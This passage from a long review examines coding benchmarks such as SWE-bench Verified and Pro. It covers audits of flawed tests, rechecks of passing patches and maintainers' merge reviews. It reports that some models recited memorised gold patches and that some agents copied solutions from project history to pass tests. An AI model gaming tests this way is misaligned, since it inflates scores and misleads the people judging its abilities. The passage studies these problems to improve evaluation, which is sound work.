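The bugs that agents find also differ in kind from those that maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing support for some variant of an input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to fix what visibly fails when they use a program, while agents notice faulty logic as they read the code. They estimate that, at their present pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years.

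A GitHub issue describes a fault and also shows that it bothered somebody enough to report it. SWE-bench gives the model this information, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

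## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: flawed tests and memorised answers

The developers who wrote the SWE-bench tests were checking their own fixes, so a test may require something the issue never mentions. In the task `scikit-learn__scikit-learn-14520`, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, and checks the exact wording of the warning. The developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model isn't given.

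OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how much its models could do on their own, and tasks like this one made them look less capable than they were. In 2024 it worked with the creators of SWE-bench to select 500 fairer tasks, called SWE-bench Verified.

### How reviewers chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark's tasks were chosen. Ninety-three developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 randomly selected SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each task. They judged whether the issue gave enough information and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid fixes. They scored each question from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), and a 2 or 3 from any reviewer on either question removed the task.

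The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many tasks having both faults. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems, which left about 539. From those, it kept as many of the time-consuming tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

This rule removes many good tasks. If each reviewer independently objected to one good task in five by mistake, the rule would remove about half of them (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). OpenAI accepted that loss to be surer of the tasks it kept. But a flawed task still stays in if all three reviewers miss the flaw.

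Most of the selected tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. In the original set, about 22% of the tasks would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified with the best harness OpenAI tried, compared with 16% of the original set. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which explains some of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, most clearly short ones, which suggests that the reviewers removed many tasks that no model could fairly pass.

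### The scores since 2024

Within two years, the best score went from a third of the tasks to nearly all of them.

| Date | Best reported score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o |
| About August 2025 | 74.9% | |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 |

The first score comes from OpenAI's 2024 announcement and the next two from its February 2026 audit. The last two come from R&D World (2026), which compiled them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. The 95.5% score appears to be the highest published for Verified. The companies used different harnesses and settings, so the table is not a controlled comparison.

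Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, called Verified "saturated" at 93.9% in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A saturated benchmark has too few unsolved tasks left to separate the best models. Press added that models below that score still had room to improve.

### The audit of 138 tasks

In February 2026, before the best score jumped to 93.9%, OpenAI was trying to explain why progress had slowed to six points in six months. The remaining failures could have been due to limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

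OpenAI examined the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention.
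- The other 7 tasks had various other flaws.

The tests in the first two groups are overly strict.

The task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551` belongs to the first group. The issue concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can add "type hints" to their code, such as a note that a value should be text, and the user wants the diagrams to show them. The developers wrote a new function called `get_annotation` as part of their fix, and the first lines of the test file import it by name:

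```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`. If a model solves the problem without adding a function of that name to that module, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the patch fails even if the diagrams are correct. Jimenez and colleagues had a filter for tests that call newly introduced functions, but it evidently missed this task, and so did the reviewers in 2024.

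In `sympy__sympy-18199`, from the second group, the tests cover more than the issue does. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers, a, n and p, and looks for a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, it doesn't return 0 when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17.

The developers fixed this together with two other issues, and their pull request also made the function work when p isn't a prime number. The task description mentions only the missing 0, but the hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

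The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of Verified, whose error rate Epoch AI had earlier called "relatively low". The true rate is probably higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Few of them can have tests that reject most correct fixes, since o3 solved them consistently, but they could still have low-coverage tests.

### How a score can exceed 83.6%

If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The February record of 80.9% is below that limit, but the later scores are above it. At 95.5%, Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 tasks on average. Even if all of those were flawed tasks, it still solved about 60 of the 82.

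So 83.6% was not a true ceiling. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so models could still solve some of them. It had chosen tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, which included any that o3 solved only some of the time. A test can reject many correct fixes and still accept the one that a particular model writes. In the SymPy task, a model that studied the whole function might also notice and repair its other faults, and so pass, although it had not been asked to repair them. Reviewers may also have been too harsh on some tasks.

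Models can also guess what a test requires. OpenAI concedes that some might think to create a function called `get_annotation`, though they would also have to put it in the right module. Stronger models may guess better because they follow a project's naming conventions more closely. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for a pass when the test requires an arbitrary detail, such as the full text of the scikit-learn warning.

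Memorisation is the more worrying explanation. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. One was `django__django-14725`, where the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the name of this Django parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and a plan to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django added the parameter in version 4.1.

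GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes, which describe the parameter, without having seen the benchmark. A programmer who knew later versions of Django would have had the same advantage. But when a model repairs current software, the release notes for later versions don't exist yet, so a score that depends on such knowledge overstates how well the model would do.

An agent can also look up the answer while it works if its harness allows it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs that prevent this by blocking the network and deleting all project history after the date of the issue. These precautions don't affect what a model learned in training.

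OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes to the newest scores. Memorising the Verified tasks is unlikely to explain all the recent progress, because the same models also improved on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found less contamination. In the R&D World table, Mythos 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points on Verified and 11.1 points on Pro.

### Patches recited from memory

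To look for memorised answers more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer and could write the opening words of the other model's reply.

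After every turn, another model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". A further judge checked the strong cases for whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its questions. OpenAI's researchers then read the strong examples they published.

The clearest published example is `django__django-11099`, the task about usernames that end in a newline. Given only the task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced both changed lines of the gold patch, with the correct file and line numbers. In the issue, Grosse had suggested a pattern starting with `\A`, but Gemini gave the developers' version, which starts with `^`, so it had memorised the fix and not just the suggestion. It reproduced the issue text only approximately.

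The GPT-5.2 example is less exact than OpenAI suggests. It concerns `django__django-11451`, where Django should stop a login attempt early if the username or password is missing. After a hint with part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 gave the right file, function and condition. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines in a different place. The gold patch adds them after a step that looks for the username under another name:

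```
         if username is None:
             username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
+        if username is None or password is None:
+            return
```

GPT-5.2 put the check before that step. Some websites identify people by email address and pass it to Django as `email` instead of `username`. With GPT-5.2's version, Django would reject such a login before reading the address. GPT-5.2 did describe its patch as "approximate, from memory". The check's condition also appears in Augustin's original report, so GPT-5.2 may have memorised it from there.

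For the task `astropy__astropy-13236`, Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The gold patch only deletes those lines, which were part of the old code that every model receives at the start of the task. The recital shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy and could identify the part the developers had changed. It is weaker evidence that Claude had memorised a fix, because the question already included the fact that the change stopped an automatic conversion, and these lines perform that conversion.

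The three examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the projects' code and fixes in training. They don't show how common this is, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks had strong contamination. OpenAI reports that models did better on tasks they had seen, but gives no figure, so it's unclear how much memorisation helps in a normal run, without prompts designed to draw it out. The probe can also miss contamination, since a model may use knowledge that it can't recite on request. OpenAI chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and they may differ from the models with the highest scores.

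OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers.

### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Access |
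|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | private, to check later whether models have overfitted to the public part |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | private code bought from startups, with published scores |

The tasks are longer than those in Verified. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and every task needs at least 10 changed lines. Deng and colleagues limited each project to 100 tasks, so no project can dominate the score as Django does in the original SWE-bench. The public part covers Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and includes new features as well as bug fixes.

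To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues took the public and held-out tasks only from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences let anyone use the code, but require people who distribute software based on it to share their own code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this requirement to deter AI companies from training on the code. The deterrent is only legal, and the code is still on the open web, so the private code from startups offers stronger protection.

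To make the tests fair, people rewrote the task descriptions. Each task has a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. One task comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. Its problem statement is a request to add Google Books as another source of book data. The requirements include that `scripts/affiliate_server.py` must contain a function named `stage_from_google_books`, and that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

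With requirements like these, a model can't fail merely because it chose another name. But they also leave an engineer much less to work out than an ordinary complaint would. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they test whether a model can carry out a detailed request rather than resolve an ambiguous one.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the additions by removing them. When the models were given only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to correct solutions that didn't match what the tests checked for. The requirements also specify what to build, so their removal may explain some of the drop more simply.

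The score still depends only on whether a patch passes the tests. Deng and colleagues leave checks of performance, security and code quality to future work, so a correct but slow patch gets full credit unless it is slow enough to fail a test.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's second audit. Much of that rise reflects how the first models were tested.

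The 23.3% matches a score that Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort and without the cost limit, GPT-5 scored 41.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% with the limit and 42.7% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score without the cost limit, 43.6%. The rise from 43.6% to 80.3% is about 37 points, compared with 57 from 23.3%.

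The failures in the limited runs also suggest that the setup held models back. At high effort, GPT-5 failed 541 of the 731 tasks, and in 394 of those cases it never submitted a patch. A model that classified the failures attributed nearly all of these cases to incorrect tool use. The early scores therefore reflect how well a model handled one harness as much as its skill at repair. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, uses one setup for all models, which makes their scores easier to compare.

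The models of 2025 did worse on the startups' private code than on the public code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of the commercial tasks, and GPT-5 at high effort solved 15.7%. GPT-5's result is 10 points below its public score with the cost limit and 26 points below its public score without it. Deng and colleagues don't make clear which comparison is fair. Contamination in the public part could explain the gap, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with.

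### Early criticism of Pro

The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued against the switch. Its author had checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude. The tests' most common fault was checking too little.

One task calls for a change to NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums, so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so they never check the new behaviour. The author guesses that the developers had only adapted old tests to a changed function, and that the collection process treated any change to the tests as evidence that they covered the new feature.

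In another task, from the Flipt project, a correct solution fails. The operator "is not one of" should return true for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, because 3 isn't in the list. The developers' first version got this wrong, and their test expected false. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the faulty test.

According to the post, many requirements also described details of the gold patch that no test checked. These details give away part of the solution without making the grading fairer.

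A second check came in May 2026 from Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem.

| | Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that the tests rejected | 24% | 1.1% |
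| Wrong patches that the tests accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |

If these rates held for all of Pro, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 76%, below Mythos 5's 80.3%. The 30 tasks may have been worse than average, or Mythos 5 may be unusually good at anticipating what the tests require. Datacurve also had an interest in a result that favoured its own benchmark, and the figures depend on the judgement of a language model.

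In mid-June the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. It had found that some models copied the solution from a project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The change raised the index score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, far below its results on the other tests in the index.

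### OpenAI's second audit

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, based on the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents based on Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them judge whether a model could have worked out a missing detail from the code nearby. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public part.

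In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they could consult the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI combined the results and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Besides overly strict and low-coverage tests, the reviewers found task descriptions that left out necessary information and others that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder describes an Open Library task in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

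The two audits used different methods, so their results are hard to compare directly:

| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that reviewers examined | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for choosing them | o3 often failed them | an automatic filter flagged them |
| Engineers per task | at least 6 | 5 |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
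| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Pro looks about twice as bad as Verified, but the Verified audit only covered tasks that a model had trouble with, so it would have missed most tasks whose tests were too easy to pass. On Pro, the engineers named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents named them in 4.1%.

These low-coverage tasks raise scores, while overly strict tests and missing information lower them. A model can therefore score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken. But low coverage alone can't explain Mythos 5's score of 80.3%, which means it failed about 144 tasks. Excluding the low-coverage cases, the agents counted about 170 broken tasks and the engineers about 180. Mythos 5 must have passed at least 26 to 36 of those despite their flaws, through the same mix of luck, good guesses and memory as on Verified.

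Models may rely less on memorised answers on Pro than on Verified. OpenAI's contamination probe of Pro in February found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But the probe predates the newest models, and Pro's public tasks have been downloadable since 2025.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a replacement. It stood to gain from this, because its models had fallen well behind Anthropic's on the benchmark. But the LessWrong post and Datacurve had found the same kinds of fault earlier, and a commenter on that post reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks in the whole set were unsolvable. The commenter had raised this with the project and received no reply. Scale AI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to OpenAI's audit either.

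OpenAI attributes the flaws to the source of the tasks. Developers write issues and pull requests for each other, often after long discussions, and write tests to check one particular change. They never meant the description, the fix and the tests to form a self-contained exam. OpenAI therefore wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### What companies report now

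Anthropic still reports Pro but no longer Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives these scores:

| Model | Pro | Multilingual | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 81.2% | 89.1% | 54.7% |
| Fable 5 | 80% | 86.6% | 54.1% |
| Opus 5 | 79.2% | 89.5% | 59.4% |

It also lists 64.6% on Pro for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The three Claude models differ by only two points on Pro, or about 15 tasks. Since about 200 tasks in the set are broken, that difference could easily come from how each model's habits happen to match the flawed tests. The gap of about 15 points to GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain that way, though the two companies may have used different harnesses.

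Fable 5.1 also solved 67.4% of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, which people wrote from scratch so that no answer would already be on the web. Writing new tasks addresses contamination, but it does not entirely solve the problem of overly strict tests. When Anthropic read the failed attempts, it found that the hidden tests often fitted only one reference solution. For example, Fable 5.1 sometimes failed because it had added a check for invalid input. This finding conflicts with Datacurve's own check, which put wrongly rejected patches at 1.1%, but Anthropic used a newer version of the benchmark and has an interest in excusing its model's failures.

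FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks by the company Cognition, grades patches on code quality as well as with hidden tests. Maintainers of the projects wrote the tasks. A patch fails if it changes a file outside the task's scope, even when the change is useful. Fable 5.1 got its best score, 63.6% on the larger version of the set, at medium effort. At higher effort it passed more correctness checks, but it also made more small, unrequested changes, such as a comment in a neighbouring file, and its overall score fell.

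## Patches that pass SWE-bench: second tests and maintainers' reviews

A patch that passes SWE-bench's hidden tests can still be wrong, and even a correct patch can be too badly written for a project to accept. Several studies have therefore rechecked passing patches, either by running more tests or by asking the projects' maintainers to review them.

### Running the rest of the tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on patches for SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, with resolve rates from 53.0% to 62.2% and 877 passing patches in total.

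Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the gold patch passes. This count leaves out tests that fail at random and tests of coding style. Counting these 68 patches as failures lowers the resolve rates by 4.5 points on average. In one case, CodeStory changed how Django encodes session data, apparently in a way that Django's existing decoder couldn't read. Django already had a test for the decoder, but in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run.

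### How PatchDiff finds differences

The developers' own tests may miss further mistakes. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for a test that tells a model's patch apart from the gold patch. It works in four steps:

1. It skips patches that match the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that contain the changed code or lead to it.
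3. For each function, it shows GPT-4o-mini both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It collects ten answers and gives the model two chances to repair broken tests.
4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. A test counts only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). All the developers' tests together had missed 215 of these.

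### A wrong patch that passed

The task `sympy-22714` concerns points in a plane. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also refuses the ordinary point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation is off. The error comes from a check on the coordinates, written out here as a loop:

```
for c in coords:
    if c.is_number and im(c):
        raise ValueError('Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.')
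```

Here `im(c)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For an ordinary number it is 0, which Python treats as false. But when evaluation is off, `im(c)` always returns something that Python treats as true, so the check rejects ordinary numbers too. The gold patch asks explicitly whether the imaginary part differs from zero. In the loop, that change looks like this:

```
-    if c.is_number and im(c):
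+    if c.is_number and im(c).is_zero is False:
```

CodeStory's patch puts the old check inside an `if evaluate:` block, so SymPy skips it whenever evaluation is off. PatchDiff exposed the mistake with a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit i.

| Point, with evaluation off | Faulty code | Gold patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), from the issue | error | accepted | accepted |
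| (i, 1), from PatchDiff | error | error | accepted |

The patch does what the user asked but breaks a safety check that had worked before.

### Many differences are neither right nor wrong

A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the expected behavior.

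For example, Matplotlib users couldn't save a figure as a Python object. CodeStory's patch made this possible by leaving out the canvas, the object the figure is drawn on, so the canvas is missing when the figure is loaded again. The gold patch keeps the canvas available. The issue doesn't mention the canvas, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

If 22 in every 77 flagged patches are wrong, then about 74 of the 260 flagged patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests, but PatchDiff did not flag them. Together these make up about 11% of the 877 passing patches, and counting them as resolved raises the resolve rates by about six points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, about 31% of the passing patches would be wrong.

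Half of the 22 incorrect patches broke something unrelated to the issue. In 8 of them, the mistake was in a change that the gold patch didn't make at all, which is one reason to measure the precision of edits, as PDB does. The three agents rank in the same order whether one removes only the patches that failed the developers' tests or all those that PatchDiff flagged.

### UTBoost and SWE-ABS

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, took a similar approach with many more agents. UTBoost gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. GPT-4o picks where a new test belongs, from the file down to the lines, and writes it. UTBoost then runs the test on the gold patch and on the patches that had passed, and two researchers review any case where the results differ.

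One task asks for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data. The original test covers only data points missing both the x and the y value. An agent's patch removed missing values from the two lists separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when UTBoost removed only an x value.

UTBoost found 26 under-tested tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. This rate covers only those 26 tasks, so it is not the error rate for all 500 tasks in Verified.

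Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found faults in the script that reads test results from SWE-bench's logs. In one Django task, it read the note "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting the script changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and turned 79 passes into failures. With the new tests and the corrected script, 11 of 45 agents changed rank on Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite. Amazon's agent had led devlo on Verified by 55.0% to 54.2%, but both now scored 53.6%.

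*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, produced much larger changes. It gave GPT-5 the gold patch and had it write new tests. The software finds code that affects the changed lines or depends on them, and has GPT-5 write tests for any of that code that no test has run. GPT-5 then writes variants of the gold patch, adds a test to catch any wrong variant that passes, and loosens any test that fails a correct one.

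They applied these tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The best agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The agent that had been second took first place with 65.4%, and all 30 agents changed rank. The top five had been within 2.4 points of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, resolve rates fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

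The estimates for Verified differ widely:

| Check | Passing patches | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, rerun for SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All the developers' tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff, developers' tests and manual review | 877 | about 11% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The studies use different agents, but in this comparison UTBoost and SWE-ABS tested the same patches, and their results still differ by a factor of 20. UTBoost probably misses many errors, while SWE-ABS may reject some good patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required details of the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the main result. If those 53 tasks keep their original tests instead, the rejection rate is 15.2%.

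Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. In the Django task `django-10973`, the gold patch converts a database password to text before passing it on. SWE-ABS adds a test with a numeric password, and 25 patches fail it. The request was to change how Django passes the password to PostgreSQL, and it's not obvious that this includes supporting numeric passwords. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) objects more generally that tests derived from the official fix may require behaviour the issue never asks for.

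Yu, Cao and colleagues read 100 rejected patches and assigned every one to a type of error, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35). Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided. The two groups examined different cases, but a gap that large suggests that Yu, Cao and colleagues applied a stricter standard of correctness in SWE-ABS. Their 19.8% is therefore better read as the share of patches that fail a demanding set of tests than as the share that are wrong.

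More recent work suggests that models still struggle to write tests that separate correct patches from incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, each with a set of correct and incorrect patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best setup wrote tests that failed on the faulty code and passed with the gold patch in 59.3% of tasks. Its tests also judged all the other patches correctly in only 9.2% of tasks. Some of the disagreements may come from faults in the benchmarks' own tests, which were used to label the patches as correct or incorrect.

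### What maintainers would merge

Tests can't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (2026), asked four active maintainers to review 296 model-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks as if they were deciding whether to merge them. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests.

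METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, without being told which patches were gold. They accepted only 68% of them, although their projects had merged them all. But they rated the average gold patch as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of their objections must have been small. Reviewers also often disagree about such decisions. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

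To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. This narrows the gap between the average test score and the average acceptance rate from 34.9 points to 24.2. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a patch a maintainer would merge on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for noise in the decisions.

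The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Better tests could catch the first two. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to resolve the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

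METR also calculated each model's "time horizon", the time a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These figures are rough because Verified has few long tasks.

METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one patch and could not revise it. Human developers usually get comments and revise their patches, and the gold patches were the result of that process. An agent that received the maintainers' comments might well fix many of the problems, especially problems of style. Better instructions at the start might also help.

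The reviews were also artificial because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks and may have recognised some gold patches. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap between test scores and acceptance seemed to grow over time, but METR considers the evidence for this weak, and the trend isn't statistically significant when only the best model at each point in time is included.

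METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. The patches weren't a random sample, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

### Newer models and merged patches

No one seems to have repeated METR's review with models from 2026. FrontierCode, on which Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, comes closest, since it tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the developers who wrote its tasks spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that they also wrote the criteria for grading quality, which include style and the project's conventions. FrontierCode can be rerun for every new model, which would be expensive with human reviewers. But its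 tasks were chosen to be hard, so its scores don't show whether the gap that METR found on Verified has narrowed.

Even a merged patch may need more work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. This difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people give to agents. The same agent supplied 69.6% of the later fixes to agents' pull requests. Merging is also weak evidence that a patch meant to speed up code does so, since *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 9 of 30 such merged patches either produced no significant gain or slowed the code down.

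### Errors in opposite directions

Wrong patches that pass make a score too high, while overly strict tests, like those OpenAI found in Verified and Pro, make it too low. The two errors affect different patches, so they cancel out only by coincidence. Suppose a model writes a correct patch for a share c of the tasks, the tests reject a share s of the correct patches, and they accept a share w of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

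$$c(1-s) + (1-c)w$$

The errors cancel only if cs = (1 − c)w. Datacurve's rates for SWE-bench Pro, for example, are s = 24% and w = 8.5%.

| Tasks solved correctly | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| 26% | 19.8% | 6.3% | 26.1% |
| 50% | 38.0% | 4.3% | 42.3% |
| 80% | 60.8% | 1.7% | 62.5% |

The same tests overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one, because a strong model writes more correct patches that the tests can wrongly reject and fewer wrong patches that they can accept. The rates of these two errors also vary between models. For example, a strong model's mistakes may be subtler and so pass more often. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ in how many tasks they actually solved.

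Studies that recheck only passing patches can find patches that were wrongly accepted, but not those that were wrongly rejected. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding tests to a fixed set of patches can never increase the number that pass. PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS could therefore only lower the scores. OpenAI's audit of Verified had the opposite bias, because it concentrated on tasks that a model often failed. A corrected score would require checking a random sample of passed and failed patches against what the issue asked for, rather than subtracting the 11% from one study and adding back the flawed tasks from another.

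## GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency: making repositories faster

PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS check whether a patched program behaves correctly, but not how long it takes to run. GSO (Global Software Optimization), SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, all from 2025, grade speed in real GitHub projects. Each gives the agent the code from just before a developer made a change to speed up the project, then compares the agent's patch with the developer's.

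### Slowdowns, optimisation and bug fixes

Speed can matter in code repair in several ways. When a program has become slower, someone has to find and remove the cause. A developer may also want to speed up a correct program that has not slowed down. And a fix for wrong results should not make the program slow.

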